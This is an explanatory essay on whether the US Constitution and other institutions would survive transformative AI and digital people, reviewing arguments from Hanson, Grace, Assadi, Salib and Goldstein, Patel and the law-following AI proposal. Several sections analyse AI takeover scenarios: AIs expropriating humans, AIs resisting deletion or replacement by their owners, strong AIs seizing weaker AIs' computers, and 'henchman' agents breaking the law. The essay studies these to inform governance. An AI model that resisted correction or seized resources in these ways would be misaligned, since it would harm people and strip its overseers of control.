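# Would existing laws and institutions survive the arrival of digital people and transformative AI?

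## What the question asks, and why the answer matters

People made today's constitutions, courts, property rights and elections for biological humans, who each have one body, think at roughly one speed and die within about a century. Artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most or all human work, and software that runs minds, could change who takes part in society. Some of these digital minds may have as good a claim to rights as anyone alive today. Writers on AI governance and the long-term future disagree about whether existing laws would still bind and shape society after both changes. The US Constitution is a useful test case because it has been in force since 1789, its text is short, and judges have long applied it to inventions its drafters never saw.

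### Digital people, digital minds and AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote about *digital people* in 2021 on his blog Cold Takes. He means persons who run on computers, whether they are emulations of particular humans or humanity's digital descendants. His *Digital People FAQ* introduces the idea with a simulation of a specific person who lives in a virtual environment and reacts to virtual hunger or a virtual inbox just as the original would. Such a person could answer email for a real company, appear on video calls or steer a robot. Anyone with the file could copy it and run the copy at a different speed.

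*Digital minds* is a wider term that covers every computer system that may have experiences, interests or a claim to moral or political status, including AIs that resemble no human. The difference matters for law because existing rights were written for humans. An emulated American would remember voting and would presumably want most of what the Bill of Rights protects, but a mind built for some other purpose might have interests that the Bill of Rights doesn't address.

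Karnofsky thinks a digital person would have feelings, and his Cold Takes piece argues for this with a thought experiment. It imagines replacing the neurons in a person's brain one at a time with electronic parts that take the same inputs and send the same outputs, until no biological neurons remain. The person's behaviour never changes, because the outputs never change. Nor could the person notice their experience fading, since they might then remark on it, which would be a change in behaviour. The weak point is the inference that experience hasn't changed because the person can't report a change. Someone who believes consciousness depends on living tissue can accept that the outputs stay the same and still think the experience has gone. The philosopher Robert Long discusses this dispute in *Digital people*.

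Whether digital people would be conscious matters less here than one might expect, because a constitution would have to deal with them either way. Karnofsky argues that digital people who weren't conscious would still believe they were, and would still be enormously productive. There would be so many of them that they would probably still determine what the long-run future looks like, including for biological humans.

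The law already separates legal status from consciousness. *Legal personhood* is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it, so they can own land, sign contracts and defend themselves in court, though nobody thinks they have feelings. A legislature could therefore grant legal personhood to an AI without feelings to make it easier to trade with, and could also deny it to a digital person who has feelings.

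An emulation of a brain also differs from a chatbot that imitates someone well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of physical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none.

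An AI model trained on brain scans instead of diaries still has the problem. Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), its researchers plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging data from roughly 100 people. By the definitions above, that model would be a simulation. Functional MRI, one of the project's two methods, cannot pick out single neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it too coarse for emulation.

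*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human can. The first term describes AI's effects and the second its abilities, so AI could be transformative without being AGI. For example, AI that automated only research and office work might transform society well before any machine could fix a roof as cheaply as a roofer. Institutions could therefore come under strain without AGI.

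### Where the technologies stand

As of November 2026, no AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a human, and AI has not yet changed society as much as the industrial revolution did. AI is still well ahead of brain emulation. Language models write and converse much as people do, while nobody has a faithful emulation even of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, the best recordings captured about half of that worm's neurons at once, and about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish. Researchers had mapped about one cubic millimetre of the human brain, less than a millionth of the whole, down to the synapses (the contacts between neurons). They had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that sample. Complete wiring maps exist only for very small animals. The map of a male fruit fly's nervous system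 that Google and the Janelia research campus released in September 2026 has over 166,000 neurons, according to Leong (2026), *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*.

Claims about "uploading" flies have also gone beyond what the science supports. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. The new part, the link between brain and body, had not been released when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A Russian article in Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), explains how little of Shiu's model rests on measurement. A map of the fly's brain supplied the pattern of connections and the number of contacts. A separate program predicted from images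 which chemical each synapse uses, and every neuron got the same threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell. The model was still good science because it made predictions that researchers could check on living flies, and some of them held.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the hobby projects that followed the September map and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The maker of the Beat Saber video-game demo conceded that it worked on one track and did not generalise to others.

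A simulation also doesn't become an emulation just by being large. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, describes how researchers at Fudan University used a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of simulated time. The team had extrapolated the model's wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the synapses it should have.

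Forecasts for human emulation are correspondingly imprecise. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) treats emulating animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, as feasible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at the low end. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons suggests that human emulation could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he calls these figures optimistic and would allow another 20 to 50 years. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap put the chance at about 50 per cent by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). These are judgements by people close to the field, and they assume money that nobody has yet committed. By the survey's estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

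Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, pieced together from many brains. Such an emulation would have no original citizen whose rights it could claim to continue.

Karnofsky thinks advanced AI could speed up research so much that digital people arrive within a few decades, though he does not expect neuroscience alone to deliver them soon. Some evidence supports this. Checking the tracings of neurons by hand used to be the most laborious step in mapping a brain, and a Google Research program has cut that labour about eightyfold. Schons doubts that the whole process would speed up as much, because chemistry limits how fast tissue can be sliced and stained.

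For institutions, the order of events may matter more than the dates. If the slow estimates are right, AI has decades to change courts and legislatures before any digital person appears. If Karnofsky is right, AI will bring about digital people. In both cases, digital people would live under whatever laws and institutions had survived the AI transition.

### Four ways to carry over

To *carry over* is to persist through that transition, and people who argue about whether the Constitution would carry over can easily mean different things. Imagine the United States in 2080. Lawyers still cite the Constitution every day and no one has repealed it, so its text stays in force. Congress meets, the Supreme Court hands down judgments and voters choose a president every four years, so its offices keep working. But AI systems run the army, the power stations and nearly all large companies, and they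 settle the important questions among themselves. When the Court orders them to stop a project, they continue, and no one can make them stop, so the Constitution no longer binds the strongest actors. The project takes a family's farm, and the family wins its case for compensation but never receives the money, so the Constitution no longer protects the people it used to protect.

With small changes to the story, the law survives in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the AIs obey the Court because they want a referee for their own contracts, but the judges have come to read the property clauses in a way that leaves the family with nothing. The Constitution then still binds the AIs but fails to protect the humans. Or suppose a new charter has replaced the Constitution, and the family keeps its farm. The old text and offices are gone, but the protection remains. Most people alive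 today would surely prefer that to keeping the text and offices and losing the protection.

Two forecasters could agree on every event of the next century and still disagree about whether the Constitution survived, if one asks whether its text and offices remain and the other asks whether it still binds the powerful. The first is easy to observe from outside, but the second is harder to tell because it shows only when the powerful want something that the law forbids.

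Survival in all four senses would still leave open how digital people are treated. The Constitution could survive in each sense, with human rights intact and powerful AIs obedient, and an emulated person could still legally be the property of whoever owns the computer.

### What hangs on the answer

Even Karnofsky's hopeful scenario on Cold Takes depends heavily on law. Digital people have full legal rights, and each starts with money in a bank account and a prepaid contract that keeps them running for, say, a century from the birth of their biological original. The server company may not significantly alter their surroundings without their consent. These protections require regulators to have acted early and server owners to obey them. If the owner of a server could instead run anything on it, people could copy a person to experiment on the copies or force them to work.

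If the Constitution will still shape a society of digital people, legal work done now could matter for a very long time. An amendment on who counts as a person, or an early ruling that an emulation belongs to the owner of the hardware, would apply to minds that do not exist yet, possibly in vast numbers. Karnofsky argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, on Cold Takes, that the way a world of digital people begins could permanently fix whether it turns out very well or very badly. This would be a case of lock-in, an event after which an important feature of the long-term future is much less uncertain. Amendments are hard to get, usually requiring two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, but the effort is easier to justify if the rule will last for centuries rather than twenty years.

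If existing laws and institutions don't survive the transition to transformative AI, work on them now would achieve little. That effort would do more good if it went into how developers build and test the first very capable AIs, who controls those systems, and agreements between states, because these would help determine what sort of order comes next.

Someone who gives the Constitution only a one-in-five chance of binding the strongest actors might still favour legal work, if the Constitution would govern a long period and few others are doing that work. But an amendment drafted today would rest on guesses about minds that nobody has met, and its mistakes could last as long as the amendment did. The choice of what to work on also depends on which kind of survival is in doubt. If the Constitution's text and offices are likely to survive without binding anyone powerful, another amendment would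 add little, and it would be more useful to work on means of enforcement.

There are two reasons to think existing laws and institutions might survive. Powerful AIs might themselves need law to hold property and settle disputes with one another, and might keep existing law because replacing it would be difficult. People might also build the law into AIs, so that those responsible for upholding it do so even when their owners don't want them to.

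There are three reasons to think existing laws and institutions could fail. Agents far stronger than humans could disregard human law once obeying it does them more harm than good. Institutions such as elections and courts could also continue but stop serving people, as AI takes over the work that once made governments depend on their citizens. And digital people may not fit existing norms, since a rule such as one person, one vote works only if no voter can make a thousand copies of herself before the polls close.

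## The view that powerful AIs would keep the law because they need it

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people who worry about future robots should care less about the robots' values and more about the law that robots and humans will share. Most of the undergraduates in a class he had just surveyed wanted weak, short-lived robots that would rank below humans and have no values of their own. AI experts at a workshop a few days earlier had been more willing to accept powerful robots, but most thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought they had missed the main question, which was whether everyone would live under a law that all sides could accept.

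### Choosing a country to retire to

He asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and pick another. Few would choose by looking up how each country's citizens answer surveys about values. Most would want a place where their skills pay, goods are cheap, and theft and violence are rare. Someone about to retire would care less about the market for their skills and just as much about the rest.

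Hanson says that while robots are roughly as capable as people, humans should want them as trading partners who settle disputes by law. Once robots are far more capable, he says, humans will have few skills to sell and will be choosing a place to retire and live on what they own. He expects the economy to be so rich by then that human savings would buy a comfortable life, though not a central role.

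Hanson's argument holds only if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans, a condition he states in half a sentence. A British pensioner's title to her flat in Spain is fairly secure because the same registry records her neighbours' titles. If Spain kept a separate registry for foreigners, officials could let it deteriorate without any Spaniard losing a home. Hanson doesn't explain why robots would keep one law for everybody after they had stopped needing humans. His comparison also makes the human position look better than it is, since a pensioner chooses her country and can go home if she chose badly.

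Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, at first found his claim unlikely. She expected the law to protect humans while AI was about as weak as they are, but not once AI was far stronger. A powerful creature would presumably take a person's property whenever it was worth more, after subtracting the cost of stealing it, than anything the person might produce with it. If machines can replace people cheaply, stealing could become worthwhile soon after machines overtake humans.

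Grace partly changed her mind when she noticed that this reasoning starts with one powerful AI dealing with one person and rests on the assumption that many AIs would treat many people the same way. When there are many powerful agents, a thief has to worry about all the others. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to abandon the commitment needs a majority, weighted by power, to do so at the same time. Recruiting that majority is dangerous, because any recruit might report the plot, and a bigger plot is easier to notice. Even those who could join a winning majority have reason to hesitate. Once a majority has robbed one minority and got away with it, a second robbery will be easier to organise, and some of the first robbers will be among its victims.

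Neither of these reasons depends on human psychology, so both could apply to AIs. Grace was less sure that AIs would share two other possible reasons for leaving the weak alone, compassion and a tendency to go along with everyone else. To separate the effect of law from that of compassion, she considered those whom most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression was that they fare better than they would without law. She admitted that she hadn't studied the matter much and that it isn't hard to steal from a minority under the guise of justice, so this is weak evidence.

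Grace argues that the risk of a takeover depends much more on how many powerful agents there are than on how far humans lag behind them. If three AIs together had as much power as everyone else combined, they could arrange a takeover fairly easily. If millions of AIs shared that power, they would have about as much trouble organising one as people have now, even if humans were helpless. Her main worry is an obvious dividing line between groups. If AIs are easy to tell apart from humans, each AI can guess that the others would join an attack, without anyone having to risk proposing one. Robbing humans would also look like a special case, so the robbers would have less reason to fear being next. Grace therefore hoped for a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, all under one legal system. Digital people would help to blur the line, since an emulated human running on the same hardware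 as an AI doesn't clearly belong on either side.

In another post Grace defends law on different grounds. She argues that people can't easily tell whether something cleverer than they are has the values it claims, but can more often tell whether it has kept a rule. She concedes that shared values would be far better in principle, since a whole world economy devoted to pleasing you would be better than one you had to trade with. Companies already pose this problem. A firm that customers pay to make cheap red paint may foul a river they also care about, so governments restrict it with laws. Finding out whether the firm gave its staff proper toilet breaks is hard enough, and working out whether its toilet-break policy was the best possible one by society's values would be close to impossible. Grace makes an exception for a first AI so powerful that nobody except its programmer has any say, in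 which case its values may matter most.

Grace's account covers humans who have nothing to trade, because their protection comes from the commitments that powerful agents make to one another. It is less clear what else the account covers, because she uses "law" only for rules that stop people dominating each other. She would count a statute that permitted theft from one ethnic group as a breach of the law. Law in that sense could survive even if the Constitution, Congress and the Supreme Court no longer existed.

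### Why nobody expropriates Alaska

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that the law should let AIs own property, because they would then have reason to fear that if others' property is taken, theirs could be next.

Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't take Alaska's wealth, which is roughly a trillion dollars excluding federal property. Doing so would be illegal, but 49 states are more than enough to amend the Constitution and withdraw all rights from Alaskans, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that part of the reason is that other Americans care about Alaskans. He thinks the bigger part is that total expropriation, the taking of property without consent or fair payment, would destroy trust in property everywhere. Owners in Wyoming would wonder whether they were next. Even owners who felt safe would find less to buy, because other people work and invest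 less when they expect to lose the proceeds.

Secure property is a *focal point*, an arrangement that many agents settle on because each expects the others to. Assadi argues that every complex economy needs owners who trust that they will keep what they have, and that taking everything from one group gives all the other owners cause for doubt. AIs that owned property would be among those other owners, so they would have a reason to leave human property alone. That reason would still apply if human labour were completely obsolete and people lived on rents and dividends, because it depends on the AIs' need for confidence in property generally, not on a need to trade with humans.

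The AIs' goals matter little as long as they need resources to achieve them. A common example in writing on AI risk is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Assadi points out that such a machine could work, invest its earnings and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world, but revolutions are risky, and no AI can carry one out alone when there are many others. He accepts that some goals, such as a desire to kill for its own sake, would lead to rebellion whatever rights an AI had.

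Assadi also answers Grace's worry that the stability of law might depend on human psychology. He argues that property can't owe much to instinct, because hunter-gatherers, whose way of life is closest to the one humans evolved in, tolerate far less of it than any modern society. Many such groups oblige a hunter to hand over his kill, and have ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered good hunters who refused. He concludes that large societies adopted strong property rights because they are useful for coordination, and that they would be useful to AIs too. This is decent evidence that property doesn't need an instinct for ownership, but it can't settle whether property would be stable among agents with no sympathy at all, because every large society so far has consisted of humans.

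The argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a different focal point, and Assadi names three they might choose. One is a single superintelligence owning everything. With nobody to trade with or fear, it would have no reason to spare humans. He associates this outcome with a very fast takeoff, which could result from runaway improvement in software, and he gives that improvement a 5 to 10 per cent chance.

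AIs with superhuman skill at coordination could also keep property for themselves and exclude everyone less skilled. Assadi thinks even very clever agents would probably still have trouble trusting one another. He also observes that a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, even though the man has none of Amazon's legal devices or management software.

The remaining possibility is a rule that only AIs can own property, simply because they are AIs. This is Grace's dividing line again. Assadi replies that most divisions between groups never lead to war, and that future coalitions might well include both humans and AIs. He adds that denying AIs rights would be the best way to unite them against humans, because it would give them all the same grievance. He is probably right about the grievance, but equal rights wouldn't hide the obvious difference between AIs and humans, and biological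 humans would still be the only owners who need food and can't be copied.

### When seizure would pay

Whether AIs would profit from seizing human property depends on how much the seizure would reduce the value of their own. Suppose that all wealth comes to 1,000 units, of which humans own 100 and AIs own 900, including their expected future earnings. If the AIs took everything humans own and lost a tenth of it to damage and resistance, they would together gain 90. But their original 900 would then be worth less, because each AI might be the next to lose its property and because nervous owners invest less. If it fell by a tenth, or 90, the AIs would break even. The table varies these figures, all of which are invented.

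| Invented case | AIs own | Humans own | Net gain from seizure | Fall in value of AI wealth | Loss to AIs | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI fears being next | 900 | 100 | 90 | 15% | 135 | No |
| AIs see humans as a special case | 900 | 100 | 90 | 3% | 27 | Yes |
| AIs own little so far | 100 | 900 | 810 | 100% | 100 | Yes |
| Humans own little by now | 990 | 10 | 9 | 3% | about 30 | No |

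The top row is the situation Assadi has in mind. In the row below, wealth is unchanged, but a clear line between humans and AIs makes the robbery look like a one-off, so it becomes profitable.

The case where AIs own little is a problem for his proposal. Even if the seizure wiped out every AI's holdings, the AIs would lose only 100 and gain 810. AIs that have only just received property rights would be in this position, unless they expected large earnings later. They might also be too weak to seize anything, which would keep humans safe for a time. Humans would be in danger if AIs gained strength faster than wealth. Assadi says a slower takeoff makes it easier to draw AIs into the property system, and this is one reason why.

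In the last row, humans are safer because they have so little worth taking, but only if robbing them would still alarm other owners. If humans owned one per cent of everything, an AI might care no more about their fate than most investors care about a confiscation in a tiny foreign country.

### Owners who produce nothing

The table treats AIs as one owner, but the fear of being next is supposed to deter each AI separately. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan argued that an AI that does useful work could see a plain difference between itself and humans who do none, and decide that it was in no danger.

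Assadi replied that no AI can count on staying useful. He imagines three generations of AI, called A, B and C, each more capable than the one before. The A models still have jobs when humans have none, but eventually they too will have no work and will live off their savings. If they had helped to establish that owners who don't work lose everything, that precedent would then apply to them.

This reply depends on AI progress continuing long after AIs have surpassed humans. Filan found that plausible, but he could imagine a limit at which the best possible AIs would know that nothing would replace them. Assadi suggested that fashions and ways of running a company would keep changing even then, though he conceded that this was speculative. He also gave another reason for such AIs to keep the law. Suppose that the best AIs do 60 per cent of all work, weaker AIs do the other 40 per cent, and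 humans do none. If the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand more pay. In the invented figures above, suppose that the best AIs own 600 of the AIs' 900 units. A strike that cost them a tenth of their holdings (60 units) wouldn't deter them from a gain of 90, but one that cost them a fifth (120 units) would.

Filan pointed out on AXRP that the best AIs could remove the weaker ones too, and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first. He added that an economy will probably always want small, cheap models for simple repetitive work, so the victors would just have to rebuild them. Both agreed that nobody knows how hard it will be to protect a data centre from the AIs inside it. If the strongest AIs don't expect to become obsolete, much of the argument depends on how hard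 that is.

AIs could also escape the fear of obsolescence by being upgraded. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought humans would be harder to improve because brains didn't evolve to be upgraded, while engineers could design AIs with upgrades in mind. He accepted that an emulated human would be easier to work on than a biological one, though its brain would still have an evolved layout. Digital people might therefore stay useful for longer than biological people, and depend less on the goodwill of those who do the work.

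On AXRP, Filan and Assadi also discussed whether the argument protects lives. Filan said that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, yet humans kill them without worrying about the example this sets for future AIs. Assadi answered that animals kill one another and so take no part in mutual restraint. He added that most people have never considered that AIs might judge their conduct, whereas AIs will know that more advanced AIs are coming. Filan objected that the original argument depends on what other potential victims conclude, not on how the victim behaves. He is right, but Assadi's second answer still stands, because the argument works only if the strong expect someone stronger to emerge.

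Secure property would give owners' lives some protection, since killing owners is an obvious way to get around their property rights. It wouldn't protect free speech or the vote in the same way, and it wouldn't help people who own nothing. Assadi describes humans living off land and shares, but that applies only to people who have some. Someone who had always lived on wages could starve even if every court respected every title deed.

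AIs' need for the law also wouldn't prevent a slow loss of wealth through lawful means. A heavy annual tax on idle wealth would drain the holdings of everyone who didn't work while leaving the institution of property intact. AIs that expected to retire would have reason to vote or lobby against such a tax, so the incentive Assadi describes would offer some protection. But owners can tolerate a tax more easily than a confiscation because they know in advance how much they will lose.

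### Trade as an alternative to war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), a Virginia Law Review article by law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes a similar proposal for a different reason. It models humans and AIs as two players in a game. The AIs can reason strategically and have goals that differ somewhat from human goals. They are moderately powerful, so they stand a chance in a fight with humanity but would run a real risk by starting one. Humans can switch off weaker AIs, and much stronger ones might have nothing to gain or fear from humans.

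Under present law an AI is the property of the company that created it. Suppose its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The company will want to replace the AI, which can foresee this and so has reason to resist. Police and perhaps soldiers would then take the company's side, so the AI has reason to act against humans in general. Salib and Goldstein give each side two options. It can attack, which means trying to put the other side out of action permanently, or ignore, which means pursuing its own goals in peace.

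| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it follows from a few assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, fighting destroys some of them, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, but they chose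 this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

They argue that existing law makes conflict more likely. It backs an owner's power to delete or retrain an AI, and the owner gets most of the benefit from doing so while everybody shares the risk of retaliation. The law also rules out small bargains that might give humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace, because an AI can't make an enforceable contract. Its owner can also forbid it to deal with others, take whatever it earns or break a promise to share. New criminal penalties for AIs wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

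Salib and Goldstein find that a legal right not to be deleted would lead AIs to obey the law only if the payoffs happened to be right. In their example, such rights give AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500 when AIs obey and humans exploit them. AIs then obey because attacking would bring them only 1,000, and humans exploit them because leaving them alone would bring only 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount could work, because AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to be satisfied with exploitation, which together exceed 3,999. These rights also take from humans whatever they give to AIs, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw them later.

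Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Without a court, a sale resembles a small war game, because the buyer does best by taking the goods without paying and the seller by taking the money without delivering. If whoever cheats has to pay damages, both do best by keeping the bargain, and in the model each earns 3 from every deal. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it, but courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as trading a new vaccine for computing time. Salib and Goldstein calculate that after 1,667 such deals each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

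That sum leaves out discounting, the habit of valuing later gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds are needed. But with enough discounting, no number of rounds is sufficient. If each side values every round 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of deals worth 3 each adds up to only 300. For the total to pass 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06 per cent a round. AIs could make thousands of deals a day, so the discount per round may easily be that low, but the result still depends on how much the trade is worth per year. With a discount of 5 per cent a year, trade with humans has to be worth about 250 a year to match a prize of 5,000.

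War also remains possible in the new game. If one side expects the other to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. Contract rights therefore give both sides a reason to prefer peace as long as each trusts the other to do the same, but a false alarm could still start a war. This is a big improvement on a game in which even trusting players attack.

Contract rights alone would be of little use to an AI. Without property rights, it couldn't keep its earnings, and if people could destroy it without consequence, their offers to it would be closer to threats. Salib and Goldstein therefore add the right to hold property and the right to sue in tort, or claim compensation for wrongful harm. Companies already have all of these rights. Courts could also fine an AI that had money, so legal duties would begin to have some effect on it. Tort law covers injuries to a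 person as well as damage to her goods, so these rights protect more than possessions.

Some of their evidence that trade prevents violence comes from studies of human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The Indian case supports the model directly, although it concerns people who could remain useful to each other for generations. The share-trading experiment fits Assadi's argument at least as well, because participants gained a stake in assets rather than a customer for their labour.

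Salib and Goldstein concede that the model fails once humans have nothing to sell, and that AIs would then again do best by seizing what humans own. Humans could sell their land and other resources only until AIs had bought them all. They would be safe in the long run only if their work remained worth buying.

Proponents of this view think AIs might still need people even after AIs are better at every job, because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take her half an hour and cost her $500 in billable work. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her. An AI could likewise hire people to look after its servers if its own time were better spent on something else.

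An AI can copy itself, however, so it won't run short of time as Alice does. It is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips could pay them for work that would otherwise tie up its own. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein say that an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. This is a large qualification to the argument, because human safety could depend on which input is scarce in a future economy.

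Assadi says his case differs from theirs in two ways. His doesn't assume that AIs will want to buy human labour, so it is meant to hold even when they don't, which is when theirs fails. He also says that they treat how far AIs share human goals as fixed, whereas he expects property rights to improve it. If AIs can demand wages, a company can recover its training costs only by making AIs that choose to give it some of their pay, so it has a commercial reason to work on their values. When Filan suggested on AXRP that a company able to do this wouldn't need property rights for safety, Assadi replied that the values of later generations of AI may drift, and that property rights would then be a second defence.

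The two arguments apply to different periods. Trade is most attractive to AIs early on, when humans own the computers and can still do things that machines can't. The fear of being next should be strongest later, when AIs own most of the wealth and have the most to lose. Humans would be most exposed in between, if their work lost its value before AIs had built up much property.

### Companies and pensioners

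Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks existing institutions can survive the arrival of powerful AI because they have already adapted to so much change. Nobody who wrote laws in the 1780s expected them to apply to multinational companies with billions of customers, yet the US government governs Apple without much trouble. Patel is imagining thousands of firms that gradually come to employ AIs alongside people, rather than one superintelligence that decides whether to obey the law.

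Patel argues that humans would enter that period in a strong position because they own the computers, factories and capital. AI-run firms could in theory build their own civilisation in a desert, but they would grow faster if they leased car plants and bought electricity from humans. Firms that accepted human law would therefore outcompete those that left, provided the law wasn't too burdensome. If it were, the fastest growth might move to a country with minimal taxes and no controls on AI. His argument gives governments a reason to regulate lightly, which is hard to reconcile with relying on them to tax AIs and support everyone else.

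Apple's example shows that old law can govern a new form of organisation, but it is much weaker evidence that law can bind an organisation with no humans in it. A court can fine or jail Apple's directors, staff and shareholders, and for as long as the company has existed the government has depended on people like them for taxes and labour.

Patel also considers humans who have nothing to trade, and compares them to old people supported by taxpayers. By his estimate, an American with a six-figure salary gives up about a fifth of it to support the old. Few workers would choose to give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, but they pay because it is easier than emigrating or becoming outlaws. He suggests that AIs might support humans for the same reason, though they might leave or rebel if the tax rate were 99 per cent. He thinks this is more realistic than trying to make every future AI love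 humanity, which he likens to Peru seeking a deal with China by trying to make each Chinese leader fall in love with Peru.

Tax revenue could support people without land or shares, whom Assadi's argument leaves out. But American pensioners have two advantages that humans might lack in an economy run by AIs. Workers have a reason to support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, while AIs would have a similar reason only if they expected to become obsolete. Pensioners also vote, but a state that no longer relied on human workers might stop responding to human voters.

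AIs could need courts, contracts and secure property without needing elections. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote in federal elections, and that few governments tax such outsiders so heavily that their rights become worthless. They use this to explain why AIs might be content with private rights and no vote. If AIs ran society, humans could be in the same position, keeping their houses and their right to sue but having no vote.

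## Law built into AIs, and constitutions enforced by them

An AI that obeys the law only because it needs secure property has little reason to protect elections, free speech or people who own nothing. Developers might address this by training AIs to obey the law whether or not they benefit from it. Existing law would then survive because its most powerful subjects had been trained to follow it.

### Henchmen and law-abiding agents

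Modern law addresses its commands to human beings, and it regulates companies through the people who act for them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that this won't be enough once AI agents can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, because an agent could then commit extortion without any person taking the illegal step. They want the law to place duties on the agents themselves and to require agents in high-stakes roles to refuse illegal orders.

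O'Keefe and colleagues call the alternative to a law-following AI an "AI henchman". It is loyal to its owner and breaks the law when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a theft would bring the owner $100,000, the fine is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent. The expected fine is only $50,000, so the henchman steals. If the chance were 20 per cent, the expected fine would be $200,000 and it wouldn't steal. A law-following agent would refuse in both cases. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that there may be a market for henchmen, and that loyal agents won't become law-abiding by default.

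O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government, which is also where it matters most for the Constitution. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages is a weak deterrent. Unlawful orders also need people to carry them out, and some human employees refuse. Replacing those employees with AI agents that obey every order would remove this check. They suggest that anyone who wants to use an AI agent in a government role should first have to show that it follows the law.

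Older proposals for building law into AIs required programmers to translate statutes into code, which works badly for rules that depend on words like "reasonable". Current language models can read statutes and court decisions directly. A future agent could look up the relevant law, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

An AI agent could have legal duties without any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers this the central innovation of the law-following AI proposal and looks to Spanish law for an analogue. Salib and Goldstein recommend nearly the reverse, which is to give AIs private rights so that they have something to lose. An agent trained to follow the law wouldn't need that incentive, but only if the training had worked. Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal for AIs whose goals developers have failed to get quite right.

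O'Keefe and colleagues don't ask for perfect obedience to every law. They care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and they might let an agent do something it thinks may be illegal. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report with 32 authors including Salib, describes the technology as only "plausibly desirable".

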